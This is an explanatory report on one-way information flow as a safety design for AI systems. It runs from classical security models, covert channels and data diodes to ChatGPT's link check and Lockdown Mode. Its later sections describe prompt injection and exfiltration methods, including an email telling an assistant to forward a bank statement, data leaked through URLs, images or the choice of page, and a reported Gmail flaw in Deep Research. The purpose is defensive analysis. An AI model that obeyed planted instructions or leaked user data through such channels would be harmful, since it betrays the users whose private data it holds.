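# Unidirectional data flow as a safety design pattern for AI systems: pull-only components and their limits

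## What one-way information flow means and why a request also sends information

Unidirectional data flow, in computer security, is a way of building a system so that information may pass between two of its parts in one direction and not in the other. Military computing took up the idea in the 1970s, mainly to keep secret files away from people without clearance. Designers of AI systems use it for similar reasons: they want a model to read web pages but send nothing out, or to answer questions but take no action. (Web programmers use the same phrase for a way of organising the state of a user interface, which is a different subject.)

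Such a rule is attractive because it does not depend on understanding the program it restricts. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, reasons that because nobody knows what a given program will do, it is safest to assume that every possible information flow happens, and then to remove the program's ability to cause the unwanted ones. Large language models are obvious candidates for this approach because even their developers cannot fully predict their output.

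A component is any part of an AI system with its own inputs and outputs, such as a model, tool, data store, or grader. One-way flow from A to B is a rule that information may pass from A to B but not from B to A. A return path is any route, intended or not, by which information passes from B to A. Most of the difficulty lies in finding the return paths.

### Pull, push and two restricted components

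Data can move by push or by pull. In a push, the holder of the data sends it without being asked. In a pull, the party that wants the data requests it and the holder replies.

This report uses "pull-only", which is not a standard term, to mean a component that gets data by requesting it and has no authorised way to write or send data to others. An example is a research assistant that can search the web and open pages but has no email account and cannot fill in forms. An answer-only component produces output only when someone asks and cannot start anything itself. A question-answering model with no tools is a simple example.

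Both terms describe who may start an exchange or what a component has permission to do. They do not determine which way information moves, though the two ideas are easy to confuse. A sensor that broadcasts its readings down a line with no return wire starts every exchange, and information only flows out of it. A research assistant also starts every exchange, but information moves both ways because the request goes out and the page comes in. Information also moves both ways with an answer-only model, since questions go in and answers come out, and an answer can contain anything the model holds.

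The recipient of a request learns at least that somebody asked, when, and for what. Computer security researchers recognised this early. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, distinguishes observing data, modifying it, and invoking another program (asking it for a service). It classes invocation as a special case of modification because the call leaves the receiving program in a different state than it would otherwise have been in. An ordinary call that waits for a result counts as two invocations, one each way, and each program needs permission to invoke the other. Under this classification, a component that reads by sending requests also modifies the programs that receive them.

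### How much a request can carry

Suppose a pull-only component holds a 256-bit encryption key and may fetch any of 1,024 pages on an outside website. The request contains nothing but the choice of page. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, one choice can carry

log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

To send the key, the component cuts it into ten-bit pieces, reads each piece as a number from 0 to 1,023, and fetches the page with that number. A 256-bit key takes 26 requests, since 256 ÷ 10 = 25.6. Anyone who can see the site's log and knows the numbering can put the key back together. In general, n requests, each to one of N addresses, carry at most n × log₂ N bits through the choice of address.

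Ten bits is the maximum, and a request carries that much only if the component is free to choose any of the pages each time. With two pages to choose from, sending the same key takes 256 requests. If the system's owner fixes the list of pages, their order and the time of each request in advance, the requests carry no information about the key.

A request can also carry far more than ten bits. If the component composes the address itself from 64 permitted characters, each character carries 6 bits, so a single request containing a 43-character string can send the whole key. A component that can also choose the second within a minute at which it sends a request can convey almost 6 more bits each time.

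A request can leak a secret only if the component has access to the secret and the request reaches someone who should not have it. Cached browsing, in which a model reads stored copies of pages instead of the live site, addresses the second condition.

### Confidentiality, integrity and what one arrow protects

Confidentiality is the property that secret data does not reach those who may not have it. The classical rules for it come from David Bell and Leonard La Padula; Bell (2005), in *Looking Back at the Bell-La Padula Model*, dates his concentrated work on such models to 1972–1975. Every file and every running program carries a label, a mark that records how secret it is: unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret. Writing λ(s) for the label of program s and λ(o) for the label of file o, Sandhu gives the two rules as follows:

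- s may read o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o), or "no read up";
- s may write o only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o), or "no write down".

The reason for "no read up" is plain, and Sandhu explains "no write down" with an example of three users. Tom lets Dick, but not Harry, read a private file. Dick is loyal, but he uses a text editor that Harry gave him, and the editor secretly copies Tom's file into a new one that Harry can open. Permissions on the original file don't prevent this, but "no write down" does, because an editor running at the secret level can create only files labelled secret or higher, and Harry, who has no clearance, cannot read those. Sandhu adds that the write rule applies to programs and not to people. A person with secret clearance may write an unclassified memo because they are trusted to leave the secrets out, while software of unknown origin is not.

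Integrity is the property that untrusted data does not influence decisions that require trusted data. The standard model is named after Kenneth Biba and comes from the MITRE report, which uses a database of transport routes as an example. Many unimportant programs read the database, and a few logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency. Everyone should be able to read it but almost no one should be able to change it, and a single secrecy level cannot express both requirements. So Biba gave programs and files a second label, for trustworthiness, and reversed the secrecy rules. A program may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself (no read down) and may write only to data no more trustworthy than itself (no write up).

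Sandhu shows that the two models use the same mechanism with the labels inverted, so a system that can enforce one can enforce the other. The Purdue University lecture *Integrity* points out a limit to this similarity. A program cannot leak a secret without first reading it, but it can introduce bad data without reading anything. Keeping secrets away from a component therefore protects their confidentiality but does not stop the component from introducing bad data.

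Now take a single arrow, with information passing from A to B only, and look at both ends.

| | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| A, the sending end | Open: whatever A holds may pass to B | Protected: nothing at B can alter A |
| B, the receiving end | Protected: A learns nothing that B holds | Open: false or hostile data from A may mislead B |

A one-way link protects only integrity at the sending end and only secrecy at the receiving end. A factory that sends its readings out through a data diode (a hardware link that carries signals one way) keeps outside intruders from reaching its machines through that link, but it reveals the readings. An isolated computer that takes documents in and lets nothing out keeps its data secret, but it may accept any false information in the documents. The basic Bell–LaPadula model has the same gap. It lets an unclassified program write to a secret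 file and possibly corrupt it, which is why some systems also forbid writing to a higher classification level.

Using one label for both secrecy and trust does not help. Sandhu shows that a program could then read and write only at its own level, so no information would move between levels. Two independent labels, one for each, do work, and military products have used them.

A trusted program may need to read untrusted data, as AI assistants normally do. The MITRE report offers three policies for this case. Strict integrity forbids the read. The low-water-mark policy permits it but lowers the program's trust level to that of the least trusted thing it has read, so a program can lose the permissions it needs for its job by reading one untrusted file, and only a restart restores them. The ring policy permits the read, leaves the program's trust level unchanged, and relies on the program to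 check what it read. FIDES, a system that tracks labels on the data an AI agent handles, revives the low-water-mark approach.

### Denning's lattice

Real organisations have more than two levels, and they have categories that do not rank above or below each other, such as medical and financial records. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) presents a general model with a finite set of security classes, a relation A → B meaning that information in class A may flow into class B, and an operator ⊕ that gives the class of anything made by combining data from two classes.

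The smallest useful case has a low class L and a high class H. The policy permits L → L, H → H and L → H, and forbids only H → L. Combining information from the two classes gives H (L ⊕ H = H), so a summary that draws on one secret document and nine public ones is secret. With medical and financial data, neither class may flow into the other, and a report that uses both belongs to a third class above the two. Denning shows that for the flow relation to be consistent (which requires, among other things, that if A may flow to B and B to C, then A may flow to C), the classes must form a lattice, in which any two classes have a lowest class above both and a highest class below both. This lets a system enforce the policy across a long chain of operations by checking each one separately.

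Denning's paper also identifies a kind of flow that access rules alone tend to miss, which she calls an implicit flow. For example, if b starts with a nonzero value and a program runs "if a = 0 then set b to 0", anyone who looks at b afterwards knows whether a was 0, even if the program never changed b. A component that fetches a page only when a document contains a certain word reveals information in the same way. Someone who knows this rule and can observe the component's requests learns from the absence of a request that the document doesn't contain the word.

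### Noninterference

Rules about reading and writing describe a mechanism, but a designer wants to know whether the other side can learn anything about the protected inputs. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave the standard definition in 1982. They called it noninterference, meaning that changing the protected inputs never changes what the other side can observe.

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates the definition for a machine that takes actions one at a time. Let s₀ be the starting state, α any sequence of actions by all the users, and a some further action by which an observer looks at the machine. Write dom(a) for that observer, and purge(α, dom(a)) for the same sequence with every action struck out that comes from a party forbidden to influence the observer. The machine is secure if, for every α and every a,

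output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a).

The observer gets the same result whether or not the forbidden parties did anything. Two histories that differ only in what those parties did must look the same to the observer, because purging their actions from either history leaves the same sequence.

For example, suppose two users, High and Low, share a computer, and High must not influence Low. In the first run, High takes up all the free memory, then Low asks for a block and the machine refuses. In the second run, with High's actions purged, Low asks for the same block and the machine grants it. The outputs differ, so the machine fails the test. Although High broke no rule about files, Low learned one bit about High's actions from the refusal. If each user had a separate, fixed share of memory, Low would have got the same reply both times.

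The same test shows that a pull-only component is not inherently one-way. With one key loaded, the component requests page 5 from an outside site, and with another it requests page 900. The site logs these requests, so an observer there sees a difference that depends on the protected input, and the system fails the test.

Checking every possible sequence is infeasible, but Rushby also gives a theorem, a version of one by Goguen and Meseguer, that reduces the task to checking single steps. States that look alike to an observer must give that observer the same output. Applying the same action to two such states must leave them looking alike to the observer. An action by a party barred from influencing the observer must leave the state looking the same to the observer as before. People can prove these conditions for a small program or a simple link, but not for everything a large language model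 might write, which is a reason to build the guarantee into the system around the model.

Noninterference is so strict that few useful systems satisfy it everywhere. Rushby's example is a device that encrypts messages for a network. The device encrypts the body of each message, but the address has to stay readable, so some information must pass unencrypted from the secret side to the public side. The designer can require that information pass only through the cipher or one named bypass. Military systems have a similar part, a downgrader, which is allowed to release material from a higher security level to a lower one. The bypass and the downgrader belong to the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Rushby notes that specifying what such parts must do is a separate problem.

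### Confinement and covert channels

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer who has to give private data to a program that someone else wrote can be sure that the program passes nothing back to its owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem, and it is the form of the question that best fits a pull-only component. He also observed that a leak, unlike a wrong result, generally leaves no evidence.

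Lampson's list of possible leaks begins with obvious ones, such as a program that stores the data until its owner next calls it, or writes the data into the owner's directory. A subtler leak is the bill that the owner must receive, because its amount can encode a message. On a system that stops two programs from reading and writing a file at the same moment, a program with permission only to read can still signal by holding a file open, which another program can detect. A program can also vary how heavily it uses the machine, while a second program detects the changes in speed. This last channel is noisy, but Lampson notes that suitable coding can get the message through however small the effect is, as long as it is not zero.

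Lampson sorted these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, by which he meant channels "not intended for information transfer at all". Later writers use "covert channel" more broadly. Here it means any return path through something not meant to carry messages, including timing and the choice of what to request. Bell–LaPadula does not cover these channels, and Denning also excluded them. Sandhu put their possible rate at several million bits per second on systems where nobody had tried to reduce it. Noninterference rules them out if the formal description of the machine includes them, and for that reason lecture slides from Purdue University describe Bell–LaPadula as generally weaker than noninterference.

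Total isolation, where the confined program calls no other program, is the surest way to prevent leaks, but Lampson thought it impractical. He proposed masking instead, in which the customer, not the program, determines everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. The fixed timetable of page fetches in the key example is a form of masking. It works by removing the program's choice over fetches, but this also removes whatever that choice was useful for, which for a research assistant is nearly everything. Where masking has too many drawbacks, Lampson suggested accepting some leakage and limiting the channel's capacity. According to slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner reached a similar view in a 1975 comment on the problem. He found that closing storage and legitimate channels hardly slows a system down, while closing covert channels slows it unreasonably.

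### Prompt injection

The classical papers dealt with programs that someone had written to act against their user. A language model from an honest supplier can also end up acting against its user because of what it reads.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message, from a stranger, ends with a sentence telling the assistant to find the user's latest bank statement and forward it to a certain address. A conventional mail program would only display that sentence. But the assistant receives the user's request and the stranger's sentence as one stream of text, and it may obey both. This is prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows instructions in text it was only meant to read. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, attribute it to instructions and data sharing the same natural-language channel. They call the attack indirect when, as here, the attacker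 plants the text in something the model will read later.

Integrity fails first, when untrusted text influences a decision that belonged to the user. If the assistant then forwards the statement, confidentiality fails too. The result is exfiltration, the transfer of protected data to someone who should not have it. Removing the assistant's ability to send email blocks that route, but it does not restore integrity, because the stranger's sentence can still distort the summary. If the assistant can open web pages, data can also still leak through its choice of page.

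An attack need not contain an instruction. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that stores an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday at the user's request. The agent takes exactly the steps the user wanted, but the invoice lists the attacker's account number, so the money goes to the attacker. Only a rule about where the number came from would catch this, and such a rule makes the agent less useful. When Girrens and Wang applied strict checks of both secrecy and trust to their own agent, the attack they tested never succeeded on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, but the agent's baseline score for useful work fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. They attribute most of the loss to the trust checks, because many legitimate tasks require acting on what an outsider has written.

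### Four kinds of enforcement point

A one-way rule has no effect without something to enforce it, called the enforcement point. AI systems use four kinds of enforcement point, which differ in how much has to work correctly for the rule to hold.

The most reliable way to enforce one-way flow is to leave out the hardware needed to send anything back. If a link has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, no software fault or cleverly written text can cause a signal to travel back along it. This guarantee depends only on the link being built as described and on there being no other link, which people tend to overlook.

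A separate program can also sit between the component and the rest of the world and block whatever the rule forbids. The MITRE report calls such a program a reference monitor and requires it to check every access, be protected from unauthorised changes, and be provably correct. The report also requires the checks to be as fine-grained as the policy. A mechanism that grants or denies access to whole files cannot enforce a rule about parts of files. By the same logic, a filter that approves whole websites cannot control what a component reveals through its choice of pages within a site.

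Some one-way rules depend on other parties following a convention. On the web, an ordinary request to fetch a page is supposed to change nothing of substance on the server, but whoever wrote the server's software can make it record a message or trigger an action when a request arrives. A designer who lets a component fetch pages and calls it read-only is therefore trusting every server the component can reach to follow the convention, usually without having examined any of them.

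The last option is an instruction to the model, such as a sentence in its prompt telling it to read and never to send. This is easy to add, and the model will often comply. But it makes the model part of the trusted base, and the instruction reaches the model as text, through the same channel as the stranger's email.

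## Data diodes and receive-only AI terminals

A data diode enforces one-way flow by leaving out the hardware for the other direction, usually on an optical fibre link. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes the usual method, which is to remove the transmitter from one end of the link and the matching receiver from the other.

*Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes a diode that cost about $70 to build, while some commercial products cost more than $100,000. It uses two media converters (boxes that join copper network cable to fibre) and a fibre splitter. Ethernet equipment doesn't send until it detects a signal from a partner, so the splitter feeds some of the sender's light back into the sender's own receiving port. Electrical tape covers the transmitting port on the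 receiving converter.

A firewall can also block traffic in one direction, but it does so in software, and an attacker who finds a flaw in that software can change the rules. A diode has no such rules, but a second link can still bypass it. Story and den Besten connected their two test computers with an ordinary cable as well as the diode, so that one could control the other during experiments. This was harmless in a study of lost data, but in a power station the second cable would defeat the diode.

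### Imitating a two-way protocol

Most network software relies on replies. TCP, which carries most web traffic and much industrial traffic, opens every connection with a three-step exchange, and the receiver then acknowledges data as it arrives, so a TCP connection cannot cross a diode.

Operators solve this by putting a proxy, a program that stands in for the absent party, on each side. The proxy on the sending side responds to the sender as the destination would, then pushes the data through the diode in packets that need no reply. The proxy on the receiving side reassembles the data and opens its own connection to the real destination. The original sender gets an acknowledgement, but it confirms only that the sending-side proxy has the data.

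A diode also makes pulling impossible, because the request would have to travel the wrong way. A component behind an inbound diode gets only what someone on the other side chooses to push. One workaround is to push a copy of an entire database across and let the component query the copy. Its queries then stay on its own side, so it can't leak information through them, but someone has to decide in advance what to copy.

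### Letting data out and letting data in

Data diodes have two main uses. Nuclear power plants use them to send readings out while keeping intruders away from the controls. Military and intelligence networks use them to bring in public or less secret material while keeping secrets from leaving.

Official guidance for industry mostly concerns diodes that only let data out. Many sites sort their equipment by the Purdue model, in which levels 0 to 2 hold the sensors, valves, controllers and local control screens, level 3 supervises the whole site, and levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. In its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards institute NIST offers a diode as an alternative to a firewall. For example, a diode between levels 2 and 3 may protect everything below it from an attack at levels 3 to 5. NIST describes firewalls as typically the main protection,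 and advises considering firewall rules as strict for outgoing traffic as for incoming traffic, because practice on outgoing traffic varies considerably.

This arrangement suits language models fairly well. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in several countries, states that sites typically use smaller predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant. If that data leaves through a diode, a language model can analyse pump readings but cannot send anything back through the diode to the pump.

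CISA warns that attackers can use centralised operational data to plan more targeted damage. The model's output can also reach the plant through staff, such as when an engineer reads its maintenance advice and changes a setting. The diode cannot prevent this, and a site that runs a model for maintenance advice would not want it to.

### Sending without acknowledgements

A receiver behind a data diode cannot request a missed packet again, as it could on an ordinary link, so the sender has to estimate how many packets will be lost and compensate in advance.

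Story and den Besten measured how well this works by sending a billion bits of random data 10,000 times in each of many configurations. With netcat, a standard tool with no protection against loss, 93.89% of transfers succeeded. In their Linux tests with a minimal program of their own, 99.99% of the loss happened because the receiving program emptied its buffer too slowly and the operating system threw away whatever arrived in the meantime. The fibre was rarely the cause. Sending more slowly did not always help. When the receiving program read packets and wrote them out in a single thread, 99.61% of transfers succeeded at full speed but only 32.62% at 500 megabits per second.

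The simplest remedy for packet loss is to send the data more than once. Pydiode, a program by Story and den Besten, sends each group of 100 packets twice. Packets tend to be lost in bursts, but the second copy of a group starts only after the first copy ends, so a burst of up to 100 packets leaves at least one copy of each packet. With this setting, every transfer succeeded, but the average transfer time on Linux at full speed rose from 1.21 to 2.35 seconds.

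Forward error correction can do the same job with less extra data. The sender calculates additional packets from the original ones, and the receiver uses them to reconstruct missing packets, up to a limit. Lidi, an open-source program that uses this technique, adds 2% extra data by default, and 99.29% of its transfers succeeded at that setting. With 50% extra data, all transfers succeeded, taking 1.61 seconds on average. The large margin is necessary because one burst of losses can destroy many packets from the same block.

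Ten thousand successes in a row are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence). The receiver can detect a failure because pydiode sends a digest, a short value computed from all the data, for comparison. But the receiver cannot notify the sender, so a person or some other link has to do it.

### The NRL Pump

In *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, Kang and Moskowitz (1993) of the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) looked for a compromise between a link with no acknowledgements, which is unreliable, and an ordinary link, which leaks. They considered a low-security system, Low, that sends messages to a high-security system, High. Low needs acknowledgements to determine when to delete a message and when to resend it. But even an acknowledgement containing only "received" can carry a secret, because High can vary when it sends it.

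Suppose hostile software runs on both systems. High acknowledges after a time t to signal a 0 and after 2t to signal a 1. Let N(k) be the number of different bit strings that High can send in a total time k. The last bit took either t or 2t, so

N(k) = N(k − t) + N(k − 2t).

This is the Fibonacci rule, under which N grows by a factor of about 1.618 (the golden ratio) for each additional t. The capacity of the channel is therefore

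C = (log₂ 1.618) ÷ t ≈ 0.69 ÷ t.

If t is one millisecond, the capacity is about 694 bits per second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in under 0.4 seconds. Using more than two delays raises the capacity, but never above 1/t bits per second.

The Pump sits between the two systems and has a buffer that holds n messages. When Low sends a message, the Pump stores it and acknowledges it. The Pump then delivers the message to High and keeps it until High acknowledges it. Low therefore waits for the Pump instead of High, unless the buffer is full. In that case, the Pump can't accept another message from Low until High takes one, so High again controls how long Low waits. Hostile software on High can cause this by not taking messages.

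To limit this channel, the Pump keeps a running average of High's recent response times and delays its own acknowledgements by random amounts, so that Low's average wait roughly matches High's average. Low then seldom gets far enough ahead to fill the buffer, and the random delays add noise to any signal that gets through. If High stalls to fill the buffer, the average rises and the channel slows. Kang and Moskowitz chose a distribution of delays with no upper limit, because with a maximum, any longer wait would reveal to Low that High had caused it. The delays barely slow honest users, since in the case that matters High is the slower party and already limits the transfer rate.

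Kang and Moskowitz put the worst-case capacity at 1 ÷ O without the random delays and 1 ÷ (n × O) with them, where O is the shortest time in which Low can get an acknowledgement and n is the number of messages the buffer holds. If O is one millisecond and the buffer holds 100 messages, the delays lower the limit from 1,000 bits per second to 10. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit key takes about 26 seconds and leaking a one-megabyte file takes more than nine days, so the Pump protects large files much better than it protects keys.

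The lower figure rests partly on judgement. One strategy is for High to signal by shifting the average itself. Kang and Moskowitz called a full analysis of this strategy quite complicated and wrote that they "feel" the limit still holds. *Directed information and the NRL network pump* (Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, 2010) later modelled the Pump in certain situations as a communication system with feedback.

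Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck's *The Pump* describes how the laboratory went on to build the device. By design, it does not satisfy noninterference, because Low can observe something that High influences. The Pump is also part of the trusted base, because it can send signals to Low and must never pass on High's messages, whereas a diode has no means of sending them.

### An AI terminal fed by broadcast

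Srinivasan and Vasu (2026) apply the inward-pointing design to an AI system in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*. They propose that clinics, financial firms and defence sites use a terminal that runs a language model on its own hardware. In its strongest form, the terminal has no network connection, and data arrives by satellite, television or radio broadcast through a receiver with no transmitting circuitry. Srinivasan works at a company, 6Hats AI Labs, and the preprint discloses a provisional patent application on parts of the design. It describes a prototype with a small model of about two billion parameters but leaves performance measurements to future work.

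In a clinic, a central server encrypts a patient's data and broadcasts it to one terminal. The patient's phone displays the decryption key as an optical signal, which the terminal reads with its camera. At the end of the session, the terminal displays its output on its screen as an optical signal, which the phone reads.

Srinivasan and Vasu consider two adversaries. The remote adversary can control any machine on any network connected to the institution, including its suppliers' machines, and may have a state's network capabilities. But it cannot touch the terminal, show anything to its camera, plug in a device, or operate radio equipment near its antenna. The physical adversary can do all of these things.

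Their central theorem is that the terminal's remote attack surface is empty. They list every interface through which someone could put data into the terminal or get data out, and classify each as reachable remotely, by line of sight, or by contact. The camera and microphone need line of sight, the USB ports need contact, and the broadcast receiver needs a radio transmitter nearby, so no interface is in the remote class.

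The argument rests on four assumptions:

- nobody tampered with the hardware or firmware before delivery;
- the encryption is sound;
- the terminal checks a digital signature on all broadcast data before processing it, and rejects anything unsigned;
- the site controls physical access to the terminal.

Srinivasan and Vasu call trust in the hardware the design's "most load-bearing unexamined assumption", since the terminal cannot verify it while running.

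### Whether the theorem adds to its definitions

The security results for the terminal follow mostly from the definitions. The terminal is defined as having no network interface, and the remote adversary as acting only through networks, so this adversary has no interface to attack. According to a companion theorem, attackers who spread from machine to machine cannot reach the terminal. The theorem represents the institution's network as a graph whose points are the devices with network interfaces, so a device without one is not in the graph.

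A short proof can be useful if its definitions match the world, but some of the definitions here don't match it well. The broadcast receiver does not fit any of the three reachability classes, so Srinivasan and Vasu give it a fourth, the ability to transmit radio signals near it. They acknowledge that powerful antennas and broadcast stations can transmit from far away, but they count anyone who does this as a physical adversary because it takes special equipment. An attacker many kilometres away therefore counts as "physical", and the remote set stays empty.

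The sending end is a bigger problem. Broadcast data comes from an operator's computers, which may well be on a network. Someone who broke into them remotely and obtained the signing key could send the terminal anything they liked with a valid signature. Srinivasan and Vasu state in their proof that forging data requires physical compromise of the signing system, but they do not include this among their assumptions. Elsewhere they accept that a stolen key would let an attacker install malicious firmware, but they treat this as a supply-chain threat rather than a remote one. Keeping remote attackers out therefore depends on the signature and the operator's care with the key. The one-way link does little to stop them, because an attacker who only wants to send something in does not need a reply.

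A more substantive theorem is that no software on a receive-only terminal can transmit on the broadcast channel, because the terminal lacks the hardware to do so. An inspector could check this by looking at the device. The theorem supports a claim about confidentiality on that channel, which inward-pointing diodes have always offered.

### Hardware and policy

Srinivasan and Vasu also rate ways of making an inbound link one-way by whether software on the terminal could undo them.

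| Inbound link | What stops the terminal sending | Rating by Srinivasan and Vasu |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall rule | Software | Not one-way |
| Ordinary network card with outgoing traffic disabled | Policy in the operating system | Conditional |
| Software data diode | Software or firmware | Conditional |
| Hardware data diode | Hardware | One-way |
| Receive-only satellite, television or radio | No transmitter on that frequency | One-way |

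"Conditional" means that nothing leaves while the software works correctly, although the hardware could still transmit. The distinction between hardware and policy is the most useful part of the preprint for buyers, because a supplier could call any of these links one-way. However, the first two rows differ only slightly, because the detailed description shows that the second configuration also relies on firewall rules, both on the terminal and at the edge of its network.

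Srinivasan and Vasu say their security argument covers the conditional links as long as the policy holds. This is doubtful for the ordinary network card. Such a card gives the terminal a network interface, which makes the terminal a point in the graph, so the premise of the graph theorem fails. Disabling outgoing traffic also doesn't stop an attacker on the same network from sending packets in, and the card and operating system must handle those packets before any program can check a signature.

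### What still gets in and out

A valid signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are true or safe. Srinivasan and Vasu list several kinds of harmful input that could arrive by broadcast, such as malformed packets, data designed to exhaust the machine's resources, and poisoned model updates, and rely on the signature to exclude them. Their list omits prompt injection, which a signature would not stop. If a stranger's letter in a patient's file contains an instruction to the model, the operator will sign and broadcast it with the rest of the file. The terminal will accept it as authentic, and the model may follow it.

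The model's answer then leaves the terminal through the patient's phone. Srinivasan and Vasu place the phone outside the terminal's trust boundary and acknowledge that an attacker who had already compromised it could use its camera to steal the decryption key. They class this as a physical attack because the phone has to be at the terminal. But the patient brings it there for every session, so the attacker doesn't need to be there. The phone also shows signals to the terminal's camera, which gives anyone who controls the phone remotely a second way into the terminal.

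Even in normal use, information travels from the terminal back to the operator. The phone scans a code when a session starts and another when it ends, then forwards the terminal's identity and the session's times and length to the operator's server. Srinivasan and Vasu present this as a way to monitor terminals without adding a channel. Operators depend on these scans because the terminal cannot acknowledge anything by broadcast. After they send a restart command, the first sign that it worked is the next patient's session. To withdraw a compromised terminal's credentials, they must wait for the next broadcast cycle, and the terminal cannot itself confirm that the order arrived.

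## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and reading the web from a cache

ChatGPT runs on servers with ordinary two-way network connections, so OpenAI has to enforce any one-way rule in software. Such a rule matters most when the assistant browses the web while it has access to private data, such as a user's email or an uploaded contract.

### How a page request carries data out

Websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, and OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how attackers use these logs to steal private data. The attacker plants instructions on a page to make the model open an address on the attacker's site with private data, such as a document title, added to it. The attacker then reads the data in the site's log. Images can leak data in the same way, because loading an image requires requesting its address. The user may notice nothing,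 since images and link previews load in the background and the model's written answer need not contain anything private.

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", has a simple test for when an AI agent is open to this kind of theft. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three things:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images an attacker could control;
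- the ability to communicate outward in a way that could carry the data to the attacker.

People easily underestimate the last item, which Willison says includes any tool that can make a web request, load an image, or even show a link for the user to click. One tool can also supply all three conditions. His example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The connector could read public comments from strangers, open private code, and publish proposed changes.

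ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which browses the web to compile long answers, met all three conditions when users linked it to their Gmail accounts. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) reports that the security firm Radware found a flaw that could have let attackers extract Gmail data. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces part of an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, an email that looked like routine correspondence about a staff restructuring. The attack worked in 50% of tests in which the user asked for deep research on the day's emails.

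A filter that looks for malicious text is one possible defence, but OpenAI finds that such filters don't usually catch well-developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. Willison calls a 95% detection rate a failing grade in web security. At that rate, an attacker who makes 14 independent attempts has a better than even chance of getting through. Removing one of the three conditions avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

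### OpenAI's check on links

OpenAI's link check keeps live browsing but restricts which addresses an agent may open without asking. OpenAI gives two reasons why a list of trusted websites, though simpler, isn't enough. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so an address on a trusted site can lead to an attacker's site. A strict list also causes frequent warnings, which people learn to click through.

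The link check therefore looks for the exact address in a record of addresses found by a crawler, a program that collects public web pages as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If the address is in the record, the agent opens it automatically. Otherwise, the system tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the address may contain information from the conversation. An address that a model has just assembled from someone's private data is unlikely to be in the record.

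OpenAI claims only that the check stops an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. But an agent can also leak data through its choice among public addresses, as in the earlier example of a key and 1,024 pages. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a review by a security researcher who reported this type of leak to OpenAI in 2023, notes that OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges the problem. The review suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. This would hamper an attacker who has only a few pages in the crawler's record, but it would make little difference with 1,024 pages, because 26 choices without repeats can still carry about 259.5 bits, enough for a 256-bit key.

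Embrace The Red nevertheless calls the check a significant improvement, and says a more practical risk is that OpenAI's developers may not apply it everywhere. The early version that OpenAI introduced in December 2023 was missing from some places, including the macOS and iOS apps.

### What Lockdown Mode turns off

Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that stops ChatGPT from making live page requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for organisations on its enterprise, education and healthcare plans. In June, OpenAI extended it to personal accounts, including free ones, and to self-managed business accounts. The company recommends it for people who handle sensitive data and says most users don't need it.

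The help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists these restrictions:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | No live pages | Cached pages, which may be out of date or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web | Uploading and generating images |
| Deep Research | Off | Nothing |
| Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites | Off | Nothing |
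| Canvas, a workspace for writing and code | Users cannot approve network access for code | Work that needs no network access |
| Data analysis | ChatGPT cannot download files | Analysis of files the user uploads |

Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a company that turns the mode on for its programmers has to restrict Codex separately.

### One page request with the mode off and on

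Suppose a user uploads a confidential contract and asks ChatGPT to compare one clause with advice on a law firm's website. With Lockdown Mode off, the request goes through four steps:

1. ChatGPT asks to open the address of the advice page.
2. The link check finds the address in its record of public pages.
3. The request leaves OpenAI's network, and the law firm's server can log the address and the time.
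4. The server sends back the current page, and ChatGPT reads it.

With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT requests the same address, but the request goes to a store of saved pages inside OpenAI's network. If the store has a copy, ChatGPT reads it. If not, ChatGPT answers without the page. In both cases the law firm's server receives no request and logs nothing.

Suppose an attacker plants an instruction on the advice page telling ChatGPT to open a second address that contains words from the contract. With the mode off, the link check would probably block this request or warn the user, but ChatGPT could still leak information through its choice of public pages. With the mode on, neither method works through browsing, because the attacker's server receives no request.

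This protection depends on how the cache gets its pages. If a request for a missing page made OpenAI's system fetch a fresh copy, the outside site would see that visit and could learn from it. OpenAI says that "no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network" through browsing in this mode, which would prevent this. The cache resembles the copied database behind a data diode. ChatGPT's requests still reveal something to OpenAI, which already has the conversation.

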